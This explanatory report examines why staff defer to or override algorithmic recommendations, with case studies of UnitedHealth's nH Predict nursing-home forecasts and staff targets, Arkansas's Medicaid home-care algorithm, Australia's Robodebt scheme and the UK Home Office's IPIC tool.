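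A system's good reputation with senior managers therefore encourages staff to defer to it, both because they have more reason to believe its answers and because they have a better excuse if it turns out to be wrong. The findings on social competence suggest that a system that converses fluently might give staff a better excuse than a bare score of 3 out of 20, although the experiment did not compare the two. The participants were managers, so supervisors may want this excuse too. The supervisor in the child-protection office has superiors, and may insist that caseworkers follow the score because the supervisor could then tell an inquiry that "we followed the system".

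The public seems less willing to accept this excuse than the theory predicts. Legal scholars had worried that a judge who released a defendant despite a high risk score would face a backlash if the defendant reoffended, while a judge who followed the score could blame it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, using two American samples totalling 2,765 people. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions the judge had decided alone, and in others the judge had followed or rejected the advice of an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

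Respondents blamed the judge more for rejecting an algorithm's advice to imprison the driver than for deciding alone, by about 6% of the scale. They also blamed the judge more for following an algorithm's advice to grant probation, by about 9%. They blamed the algorithm too in that version, but this did not reduce the blame on the judge. These effects were small, did not affect whether people would vote for the judge, and did not appear in a later experiment with a new sample. Rejecting an algorithm's advice was also no worse for the judge than rejecting a probation officer's.

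In the later experiment, the more respondents trusted experts, the more they tended to blame the judge for disagreeing with the algorithm. There was also some evidence that respondents who saw agreement as a failure to use one's own judgement blamed the judge more for agreeing.

This is evidence against the liability account, but it doesn't refute it. Judges act on the blame they expect, which may be more than they would get. Survey respondents who read a short description also differ from voters who have seen an opponent's advertisements about the same case. And the algorithm in the survey was made by "computer scientists and criminal justice experts", whereas the recommendation in Kentucky came from a law, which is probably a better excuse. The survey also measured blame from the public, while most staff have more reason to worry about blame from a supervisor. A caseworker will hear from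 a supervisor about a needless visit long before any member of the public has an opinion on it.

### Overriding to look skilled

Staff can also be under pressure to disagree with the software. If a reviewer never does, a manager may start to wonder why the reviewer is needed. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models this worry using workers who make forecasts with the help of an algorithm. Skilled workers are more accurate than the algorithm, and unskilled workers are less accurate. Workers know which kind they are, but their manager has to infer it by comparing their forecasts with the algorithm's and with the actual outcomes.

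Suppose half the workers are skilled, and that skilled workers are right 90% of the time, unskilled workers 60% and the algorithm 75%. Forecasts would be most accurate, at 82.5% on average, if skilled workers used their own judgement and unskilled workers copied the algorithm. But this arrangement can't last. If only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, any override would prove that a worker was skilled, and unskilled workers would start overriding it to look skilled.

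In Weitzner's equilibrium, unskilled workers override the algorithm just often enough that overriding helps their reputation no more than following it. With these numbers, they override it about two-thirds of the times they disagree with it. Average accuracy falls to about 78%, not much better than the algorithm alone, and with other numbers it can fall below the algorithm's. These workers know the algorithm is more accurate than they are. They show algorithm aversion, in the sense that they reject good advice, because doing so helps their careers.

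Weitzner also shows that a less certain algorithm produces more of this behaviour. Overriding it reduces accuracy less, and skilled workers disagree with it more often, so each override looks more like a sign of skill. The model exaggerates the effect because it assumes that workers care only about their reputation, when most people also want to get the answer right. The model may help explain why judges' overrides are so often worse than the algorithm's advice, but simple mistakes could explain that too.

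In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) found the same kind of concern among real workers. Almog hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort images into categories. The workers gave a first answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. A human-resources specialist would evaluate them, and 30% would get an offer to repeat the job for double the pay. The specialist saw each worker's final accuracy and, for some workers, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

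Workers changed to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the specialist could not see them switch, and in 26.2% when the specialist could. Their accuracy was also lower when the specialist could see, at 76.4% rather than 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they were no better at choosing which recommendations to accept. They switched less even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge them on how accurate they were likely to be at the same task with the same AI. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their strong record on the platform made no difference.

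The workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. At the end of the job they could choose which quality their public feedback would emphasise. When the feedback would also disclose their use of AI, the share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled. Their fear had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to evaluate one another, with each worker's pay depending on the accuracy of the person they were paired with. They still treated three extra switches to the AI's answer as slightly worse than one wrong answer.

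Kremer's experiment found a penalty for departing from the AI, while Almog's found a penalty for agreeing with it. These seemingly contradictory results may differ because the evaluators saw different information. Almog's evaluators saw how often a worker gave up their own answer for the AI's. Kremer's managers, when they could see the recommendation, learned only whether the final decision departed from it, so they could not tell whether a person had agreed with the AI from the start or given in to it. Most offices, including the invented one, keep the kind of record Kremer's managers saw. The two experiments also differed in their tasks and in what the evaluators were deciding, so testing this explanation would require a study that varies only the record.

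If this is right, asking reviewers for an answer before they see the machine's, as most experimenters do, might make them too proud to change their minds in an office where supervisors can see both answers. It would still help them form their own view, and the office could avoid the problem by keeping the first answers out of appraisals.

### Recommendations that are unpleasant to follow

Managers are sometimes uncomfortable following an algorithm. Lin, Cheng and Humphreys asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee with the help of an algorithm that recommended either a high or a low rating. According to *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*, from UNSW BusinessThink, about 60% of managers used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating and about 42% when it recommended a low one. Their reluctance to use the low rating was associated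 with worry about damaging their relationship with the employee and did not reflect a belief that the algorithm was technically flawed.

This is *selective adherence*, following a recommendation mainly when it fits what one already believes or prefers. In the simplified model, it would be an extra penalty for following, which lowers the threshold for an override. If following the machine means an unpleasant conversation that the reviewer considers 0.4 times as bad as an error, and blame and effort are zero, the reviewer will override once they think the machine is 30% likely to be wrong.

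Letting managers adjust the final rating did not make them more willing to use the algorithm when it recommended a low one, but letting them change how much weight it gave to different parts of the customer feedback raised use of the low rating to 63%. Lin and colleagues attribute the increase to managers feeling that they understood how the algorithm worked. Another possible explanation is that managers accept a low rating more readily when they can soften it by changing the weights. Higher use of the algorithm is a good result only if the resulting ratings are still accurate.

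The caseworker also has to choose between unpleasant options. Closing a file is quick and requires no conversation. If the score were 18 and the software advised an urgent visit to a family the caseworker knew and liked, wanting to avoid a scene would be a reason to override it. The same person might therefore defer too much to low scores and too little to high ones.

### Which conditions push which way

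The models and experiments point to features of a job that an organisation could check before it looks at a single decision:

| Feature of the job | Towards deference | Towards overriding |
|---|---|---|
| What the manager can see | Whether the decision departed from the recommendation | How often the reviewer gave up their own answer |
| Which mistakes come to light | Mistakes made against the advice | Mistakes made by following it |
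| What superiors accept as an excuse | "The system advised it" | Only the reviewer's own reasons |
| What overriding requires | A signature, a written explanation or unpaid time | No more work than following |
| What following requires | Nothing awkward | An unwelcome decision about someone the reviewer knows |
| How reviewers prove their worth | By meeting targets for speed or consistency | By showing judgement that the software lacks |

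Several of these pressures can act on the same person, and they won't necessarily offset each other in a way that improves decisions. For example, caseworkers might follow wrong scores when a visit would make them miss their target, and override correct ones to impress their supervisor.

None of these studies measured the opposing pressures together in one workplace, so their relative strength is uncertain. The Kentucky evidence deserves the most weight because it comes from professionals making real decisions, although it is also the hardest to attribute to a single motive. In an office that records overrides, requires a signature for them and seldom learns what happened to the children whose files it closed, nearly every pressure in the table favours deference. The main opposing pressure is the reviewer's pride, which a supervisor can overwhelm without cutting anyone's bonus, simply by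 setting a target that staff can meet only by agreeing with the software. One insurer did much the same when it tied its employees' targets to a forecast.

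## How did one insurer turn a forecast into a target for its staff?

UnitedHealth Group, the largest insurer in the United States, used a forecast of how many days an older patient would need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents and interviewed former staff for four articles in 2023. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints the articles. UnitedHealth disputes their central claim that the forecast largely determined when the company stopped paying for care.

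### The forecast and the business around it

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible are now in Medicare Advantage, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Under Medicare Advantage, a private insurer covers patients in return for a fixed payment per person. Traditional Medicare typically pays for up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. A Medicare Advantage insurer must cover the same care, but it keeps more of the fixed payment when patients leave sooner.

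Shorter stays aren't necessarily bad for patients. Most people would rather recover at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. For decades, nursing homes also had an incentive to keep patients longer, and some billed Medicare for care that patients didn't need.

Tom Scully, who had run Medicare under President George W. Bush, saw a business opportunity in this. He bought a small analytics firm for its algorithm and renamed it naviHealth. The company offered to manage patients' care for the first 60 to 90 days after they left hospital and to share the savings with their insurers. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion and made it part of its Optum division. UnitedHealth has called the business Home & Community Care since 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

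The algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with similar ones in a database of six million earlier patients. A case manager enters the diagnosis and other medical problems, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The software then estimates the length of stay and gives a discharge date. Ross and Herman describe a case manager using it for a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. The software estimated 17 days, which the case manager immediately doubted.

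Several former employees found the software useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need. But its estimate is based on an average, so people who recover more slowly than similar patients will need more time than it predicts. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies algorithmic bias, pointed out that the software also learns from the stays of people who left nursing homes because they couldn't pay. When the reporters asked about accuracy, naviHealth could not point to any peer-reviewed study that compared its discharge dates with what happened to patients.

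### From the executives to the case managers

Patrick Conway, once Medicare's top clinician, ran the Optum unit that oversaw naviHealth. He admired the Toyota Production System, a manufacturing method that aims to eliminate wasted work, and wanted to move care out of institutions and into homes. On a company podcast, he asked about people in nursing homes, "how do we get them out as soon as possible?" UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told a banking conference that such projects were "the next wave of Optum growth". In a 2022 paper, Conway and colleagues at Optum reported that naviHealth saved more than 20% per episode of care on average. Ross and Herman estimate that UnitedHealth saves several hundred million dollars a year.

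Internal documents show that in 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep their patients' total days within 3% of the forecasts. In 2023, it lowered the limit to less than 1%. One document lists the new limit among an employee's goals for the year, and a presentation to a larger group compared the group's monthly results with it. The results were within the limit early in the year but rose above it in the summer.

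The evidence about what happened to people who missed the target comes mostly from former staff. Three former case managers said they could be disciplined or even fired for missing it. Only one of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, gave her name. Lynch said that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing several performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and for filing documents late, which she blamed on having too many patients. The target therefore seems to have been one of several reasons for her dismissal.

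The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed in a lawsuit by patients and their families, alleges more broadly that UnitedHealth disciplines and dismisses employees who deviate from the forecast. The complaint cites Ross and Herman's reporting for this claim, so it doesn't independently confirm their account.

### The cost of an exception

Suppose a case manager has ten patients, each with a forecast of ten days. The forecasts add up to 100 days, and the 2023 target allows 101. If one patient needs 15 days, 86 are left for the other nine, whose forecasts add up to 90. To meet the target, the case manager must cut a total of four days from their stays. Under the 2022 target of 3%, the cut would have been two days.

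More generally, suppose the average forecast is *L* days, the target allows an excess of *t*, and each exception takes *x* extra days. If everyone else leaves exactly on the forecast date, the share of patients who can have an exception is

*t* × *L* / *x*

If each forecast were 17 days and each exception added five days, the 3% target would allow an exception for about one patient in 10, and the 1% target for about one in 29.

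Some patients recover faster than forecast, and their unused days can offset other patients' longer stays. But even if the forecast is right on average, meeting the target without sending anyone home too soon would depend heavily on luck. The case manager in the reporters' example had 27 patients, and if each had a 17-day forecast, the 1% margin would total 4.6 days. Suppose individual stays vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of eight days, a figure chosen only for illustration. The group's total would then have a standard deviation of about 42 days (8 × √27), and the case manager would miss the target about 46% of the time even if every patient left at the right moment. To have a 90% chance of meeting it, the case manager would have to discharge patients nearly two days early on average.

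The 2023 document also says that the total includes "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. If a patient with a 17-day forecast goes back to hospital after three days, the case manager gains 14 days for other patients, the same as if the patient had recovered in three days. The 2022 document did not mention short stays. If naviHealth left them out that year, the change from 3% to 1% tightened the target less than it appears to.

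The target also made it harder to check whether the forecasts were accurate. If staff work to make each stay match its forecast, a close match shows that they met the target but is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate. NaviHealth built its database from records of earlier patients' stays. If it kept adding stays that its own staff had shortened, later forecasts would have become shorter too.

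### Scripts, audits and appeals

Training documents show how naviHealth wanted its case managers to handle resistance. The case managers had to discuss the forecast discharge date twice with the patient and the nursing home's clinicians. They were to raise it on the first visit, so that patients would not be "surprised" when payment stopped, and again 24 to 48 hours before the denial. Staff logged every conversation, and managers audited the logs.

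One document gave case managers replies to use when a nursing home objected. If the patient had a feeding tube, the case manager should point out that it had to supply 26% of daily calories to count as skilled care under Medicare's rules. If a nurse thought the patient would be unsafe at home, the case manager should explain that the forecast came from a comparison with similar patients across the country. The document then suggested asking, "Why would this patient be any different?"

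A spokesperson for naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence that would justify a longer stay. That purpose is reasonable, and the question is fair if the case manager asking it can act on the answer. But accepting the nurse's reasons would use up days that other patients might need. The script also required the person who had examined the patient to explain the difference from an average, while nobody at naviHealth had to explain why the average should apply.

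Former employees said supervisors made exceptions even harder by questioning attempts to extend care beyond the forecast date and asking whether staff who tried repeatedly needed retraining. These questions could deter even a case manager who was certain that a patient needed more time.

Patients could appeal to an outside contractor that decides such disputes for Medicare, but supervisors also watched the number of appeals. In one meeting, a supervisor presented data showing that appeals had added tens of thousands of days to stays in the first months of 2023. Lynch recalled a supervisor saying "Your appeals are high" and asking whether Lynch had found out why patients were appealing. NaviHealth said it asked patients for their reasons so that it could resolve their concerns.

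A patient who won an appeal might get only a few more days of care. One former case manager described instructions to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that naviHealth could start another review. The company said it might issue a second denial because an obstacle to going home had been removed, for example by installing a ramp, or because it disagreed with the contractor. Gloria Bent told the reporters that her husband Gary, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 and lost a third within days. He went home with a fever, returned to hospital the next day and spent three weeks there recovering from bacterial meningitis. NaviHealth declined to comment on the case.

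### The doctors who made the final decision

Only a doctor, not a case manager, could stop payment, and this is the centre of the company's defence. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth now has about 122 such doctors, called medical directors, and about 1,500 case managers who review continuing stays. The doctors receive eight to twelve weeks of training and decide each case using Medicare's criteria.

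Some staff doubted that the doctors examined cases closely. In 2021, employees in at least two states complained in internal messages that naviHealth was ending payment for patients they had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. In response to complaints about one doctor, a supervisor said the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior clinical manager later told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of the complaints and trains its doctors to read every document.

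In at least one case, a naviHealth doctor cited the forecast in arguing that a patient had recovered enough to leave care. The patient, Frances Walter, was 85 and had a shattered shoulder and a forecast of 16.6 days. Payment stopped on the 17th day, although medical notes recorded that Walter could not dress or use the toilet without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". This was in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and Walter had a different insurer, Security Health Plan. The case is strong evidence that a doctor could use the forecast this way, but weaker evidence of what UnitedHealth's doctors usually did.

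From 2019 until May 2023, staff also ran an nH Predict report when they referred a request for nursing-home admission to a doctor, according to a sworn declaration by Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president, filed with UnitedHealth's memorandum. Druga did not say in the declaration whether the doctors looked at these reports. If they did, the estimate could have anchored their judgement, as the AI's estimates did for the pathologists in Rosbach's experiment.

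The doctors sometimes changed their minds. Karl Sandin, a rehabilitation doctor in California, said he often persuaded them to approve a stay in a rehabilitation hospital, though he found that they usually had little information about the patient when they discussed a case. Most patients don't have a doctor with his years of practice at contesting denials.

### UnitedHealth's reply

In 2023, UnitedHealth said it was "false" that naviHealth used a tool to deny care or rewarded staff for denying it. The company said medical directors made these decisions using Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson acknowledged the 1% target but described it as one of several performance measures, drawn from company-wide data. The spokesperson said that supervisors would look at the possible reasons if a case manager missed the target, and that naviHealth did not apply it to any individual patient's care. That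 may have been the policy, but a case manager can lower the total only by shortening individual stays.

UnitedHealth Group repeated in its 2026 memorandum that naviHealth does not use nH Predict to deny care. The company accepted that the software helps to set the dates on which case managers review whether a stay should continue, although they can choose other dates. Both sides therefore agree that the forecast influences when someone reviews whether to stop paying, but they disagree about its influence on the decision.

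The company also argued that case managers' performance targets were irrelevant to the lawsuit because case managers may approve care but not deny it. This is a good argument if the only question is who signs the denial, but the target could still influence what case managers approve. Every extra day they approve counts against the target, while referring the patient to a doctor, who may end the stay, does not. The rule that only doctors can deny care was supposed to protect patients, but the target gave case managers a reason to stop approving care they thought necessary. The company's claim that a doctor made every denial and the former staff's claim that the forecast had taken away their discretion could therefore both be true.

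### The "90% error rate"

The patients' complaint alleges that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate, and many people have since repeated the figure as a fact about the software. The figure comes from the complaint's claim that more than 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or by federal judges. The claim is made "upon information and belief", which lawyers write when they believe something but have not yet proved it. The insurance industry critic Wendell Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the figure describes only the denials that patients challenged.

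Few patients appeal. The complaint puts the share at about 0.2%, but that figure comes from a study of plans sold in the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage. For Medicare Advantage, the Senate subcommittee puts it at less than 10% in 2022, and Potter puts it at about 12% in 2023, with patients winning more than 80% of those appeals. These figures cover requests to all insurers for advance approval of all kinds of care, so they are only a rough guide to appeals over nursing-home stays that naviHealth ended.

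If patients appeal 12 of every 100 denials and win 10, we know that 10 denials were wrong and 2 were upheld. Nobody has checked the other 88, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 10% to 98%. It is probably lower than the success rate on appeal, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But some patients with strong cases are too ill or confused to appeal, which would push the true share up.

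Even a perfect count of wrong denials would not give nH Predict's error rate, which would also have to account for patients who left on the forecast date without dispute. An appeal also settles whether a patient met Medicare's criteria on a particular day, not whether the software estimated the stay correctly.

The high reversal rate still suggests that the doctors were not catching most of the weak denials, because patients should otherwise have lost more of their appeals. In 2026, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley cited similar new findings from a government inspector general. According to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, Humana, another large insurer, initially refused 13.5% of requests for nursing-home admission, and almost all of these refusals were later overturned. The senators asked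 Humana, UnitedHealthcare and CVS how many patients receive another notice ending their coverage after winning an appeal, and how soon. Those numbers could be used to check the former case manager's account of repeated denials.

### The lawsuits in late 2026

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which began in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth denied because of nH Predict.

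In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that survived are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. Both depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept a written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make its decisions. A verdict might therefore settle who or what made the decisions, but not whether patients needed more care.

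The plaintiffs won access to many of the company's records on 9 March 2026. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records about:

- the savings on post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) that it expected from buying naviHealth
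- how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the case managers and doctors who make recommendations about that care, going back to November 2017
- how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the software
- government investigations into its use of AI in deciding claims for that care

Elkins refused the plaintiffs' requests for the source code and underlying data, for the group's overall revenue and profits, and for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees. The order left open whether nH Predict decides coverage, and the parties can argue that question later.

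UnitedHealth had 21 days to comply, and Elkins's *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) later gave it a short extension. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of the whole group. Both sides can gather evidence until March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

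Humana also used naviHealth and faces a separate class action, which Potter described in September 2026 as resting on nearly identical facts. Humana has said that only doctors issue its denials.

### Bias, cost-cutting or both?

The forecast became hard to disobey through a series of steps, and the evidence is better for some than for others:

| Step | Main evidence | UnitedHealth's position |
|---|---|---|
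| Executives promoted shorter stays as a source of savings and growth | Public statements and a 2022 paper | Patients prefer to be at home |
| Staff used the forecast to schedule reviews | Sworn declaration and former staff | Case managers could choose other dates |
| NaviHealth compared case managers' total days with the forecasts, and tightened the limit | Internal documents | The target was one measure among several |
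| Staff received scripts for objections, and managers audited their conversations | Training documents | The scripts were meant to elicit evidence |
| Supervisors questioned exceptions and appeals | Former staff and internal communications | The company wanted to understand the reasons |
| Doctors ended payment against case managers' advice | Internal messages and former staff | Doctors applied Medicare's criteria |

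The case managers who spoke to Ross and Herman doubted the forecast but followed it because of the target. This was obedience rather than automation bias in the narrow sense that Jovchevski and colleagues use. The doctors are harder to judge, because they may have given the forecast too much weight, failed to read the files, or applied Medicare's criteria correctly and reached conclusions that the case managers disliked.

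There is more evidence that the executives wanted to cut costs than that they trusted the forecast too much. A manager who cared mainly about accuracy would worry about patients leaving too early as well as too late, and would treat an appeal the insurer lost as a possible error to learn from. But Ross and Herman describe a target that penalised only extra days, and supervisors who discussed appeals in terms of the days they added.

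NaviHealth also restricted care without using a forecast. Until November 2023, its staff could not approve nursing-home care for most people who already lived in a nursing home, and had to send these requests to a doctor. One current and one former employee said the doctors almost always refused the requests. NaviHealth disputed this and said the cases needed a doctor because they were complex. The current employee recalled thinking "You tied our hands so tight" when managers lifted the restrictions. Medicare was about to start auditing insurers under new rules against denying care based on an algorithm alone, but naviHealth said it lifted the restrictions because of an internal review.

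Denial rates also fit the cost-cutting explanation, although they don't prove it. The Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. CVS's rate stayed fairly stable, so an industry-wide change is unlikely to explain the increase. Over the same period, Humana's refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals, the most expensive kind of post-acute care, rose by 54% after it trained its reviewers to assess such requests, with one presentation stressing the cost. An insurer can evidently refuse more care simply by instructing people. More refusals don't necessarily mean more errors, though. When UnitedHealthcare tested a different automated tool, an internal committee attributed the rise in refusals to evidence that the original reviewers had missed.

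NaviHealth could have told its staff to shorten stays without any software, but nH Predict added a specific date for each patient, which managers could easily audit and which seemed to come from medical evidence. It is harder for a case manager to argue with a comparison to six million patients than with a supervisor who wants to save money. The executives may have found the comparison convincing too, particularly since it supported what they already wanted to do. If so, this was also selective adherence.

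The records that Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce could help to settle the question. If naviHealth knew how often its forecasts were wrong and tightened the target anyway, cost-cutting would explain most of what happened. If nobody there had checked, the executives were probably relying on a number they had no good reason to trust, and automation bias would also be part of the explanation.

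## In what other ways do institutions take decisions away from staff?

NaviHealth's case managers could still extend a patient's stay, although doing so counted against them under the target. Some public agencies have gone further and changed the decision procedure. In Arkansas, a new rule ended nurses' discretion over how much home care people received. Australian officials designed a debt-collection scheme in which nobody had to check a debt before the government demanded the money. Britain's Home Office kept human reviewers, but campaigners who obtained its user guides say it made reviewers do more work to reject a recommendation than to accept one.

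### Arkansas: an allocation that nurses could not change

Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for some elderly and disabled people to have help at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. The Arkansas Department of Human Services had used a standard assessment since 2013, but only to decide who was eligible. In January 2016 it began feeding the assessment results into an algorithm that sorted people into "resource utilization groups" and set their hours.

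The department's reason was that federal officials had approved its new home-care programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. A reasonable argument for such a tool is that two nurses may give different hours to people with the same needs, and someone assessed by the stricter nurse may never find out. But nurses can also notice needs that the assessment misses, and after 2016 they could not add hours for those needs.

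Seven recipients sued in January 2017. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, a summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's ruling, they alleged that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%. The court upheld a temporary order barring the department from reducing their hours, and agreed that the cuts put them at risk of irreparable harm.

Coding errors are better evidence than large cuts that the new hours were wrong, because the nurses might have been too generous before. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that a software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored problems related to diabetes. A separate error in the handling of cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few. Under the old procedure, a nurse who saw that a patient with cerebral palsy had too little help could have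 awarded more.

The main rulings were about how the state had introduced the algorithm, not how accurate it was. In 2016, a federal judge found that the department had not given adequate notice of the change. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) described the ruling as a relief for more than 7,000 people. In May 2018, state judge Wendell Griffen found that the department had also failed to give the public proper notice (Associated Press, 2018). He barred it from using the algorithm until it adopted a rule correctly.

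The department responded with an emergency rule and carried on. Griffen held it in contempt of court, Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. The state's Supreme Court overturned that finding 5–2 in 2019 because, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the emergency rule complied with Griffen's order. The recipients had won the argument about notice, but requiring proper notice does not prevent a state from making bad allocations.

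By then, the state could not easily have returned the decision to nurses. A federal Medicaid official told Arkansas that it could not let nurses use discretion in allocating hours, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. State legislators heard disabled people testify that their hours had become inadequate, and two committees recommended rejecting the rules for the algorithm, but a third panel let them through. Its chairman, Kim Hammer, said that this was not "the system we want", according to the newspaper.

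Automation bias in the narrow sense could not have affected the nurses' allocations, because it made no difference whether they trusted the algorithm.

### Australia: debts that nobody had to check

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office holds a total for the year. From 2015, the Department of Human Services used an automated process, later known as Robodebt, to look for people who had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The process spread each person's annual earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that the reported earnings were right. If the person couldn't, it demanded repayment.

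Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Annual earnings are $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The person therefore appears to have hidden $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits.

None of these steps required an official to find out when the person had earned the money. The department had passed that work to the recipients, who might need payslips from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. According to Information Age, 526,000 people received debt notices. Michigan's unemployment agency also removed human checks when it automated its search for fraud.

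Some staff saw problems before the scheme began. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, expressed reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing. The more serious warning came from another department, Social Services, whose legal advice in 2014 was that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The Law Society Journal reports that Social Services told Human Services repeatedly in January and February 2015 that the law would need to change.

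This warning reached Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister. On 20 February 2015 he approved further work on the proposal by signing a document that mentioned a possible need for legislation. But the version of the proposal that a cabinet committee approved on 25 March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. It was one of 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio, so the committee probably had little chance of noticing what was missing.

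The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew about both omissions and had been central to drafting the proposal's wording. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that Withnell had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

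The government had another chance to find out in 2017. After heavy public criticism, Human Services paused the scheme, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, began an inquiry. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, met the Ombudsman's staff that January and did not tell them about the 2014 advice.

The Ombudsman later received the 2014 advice and new advice from 2017 that supported the scheme. The Royal Commission found that the new advice was wrong and that its author had been under pressure. It also found that the accompanying explanation falsely described the 2014 advice as being about a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017, the Ombudsman decided that the scheme was operating within the law, and the scheme then resumed.

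The legal warning was in writing, and senior people had read it, but it did not reach the cabinet or the Ombudsman because the people preparing information for them left it out or misdescribed it. Junior staff's fear of giving warnings also played some part. Macdonald notes that anonymous public servants told the inquiry they had felt silenced when they raised concerns, and that some left the public service.

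Ministers may also have ignored the concerns that did reach them. A government statement, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, accuses the previous government's ministers of dismissing concerns from victims and public servants for almost five years. This is weaker evidence than the findings about named officials, because the government was describing opponents it had defeated.

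Robodebt is closer to the managerial failing that Parasuraman and Riley call abuse than to automation bias. Officials who knew of the 2014 advice had specific reasons to doubt the method, and they could want the scheme approved without believing in averaging.

### The Home Office: reasons for rejecting but not for accepting

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC, to recommend which cases officials should work on next and what action to consider. Eastern Eye (2024) reported that it had been in use since 2019–20 and covered about 41,000 asylum seekers facing possible removal. According to the department's description in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2024), each of the tool's rules includes or excludes cases that meet certain conditions, managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and an official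 accepts or rejects each recommendation.

The campaign group Privacy International obtained redacted documents about the tool after a year of freedom-of-information requests. It reported in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. It argued that officials facing targets and a backlog will approve recommendations without looking at them critically.

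The Home Office told the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom-of-information law, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and has no targets for how many they accept. The Commissioner accepted this account and said that the user guides supported it. However, the case was about whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, and the Commissioner did not test how officials used the tool.

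The department's reply is also compatible with the campaigners' main claim. A manual can encourage officials to reject recommendations while the software requires a written explanation each time. Suppose an official sees 100 recommendations a day, thinks 15 are unsuitable and needs three minutes to explain each rejection. Explaining all 15 would take 45 minutes, so an official who is behind might reject only the least suitable ones.

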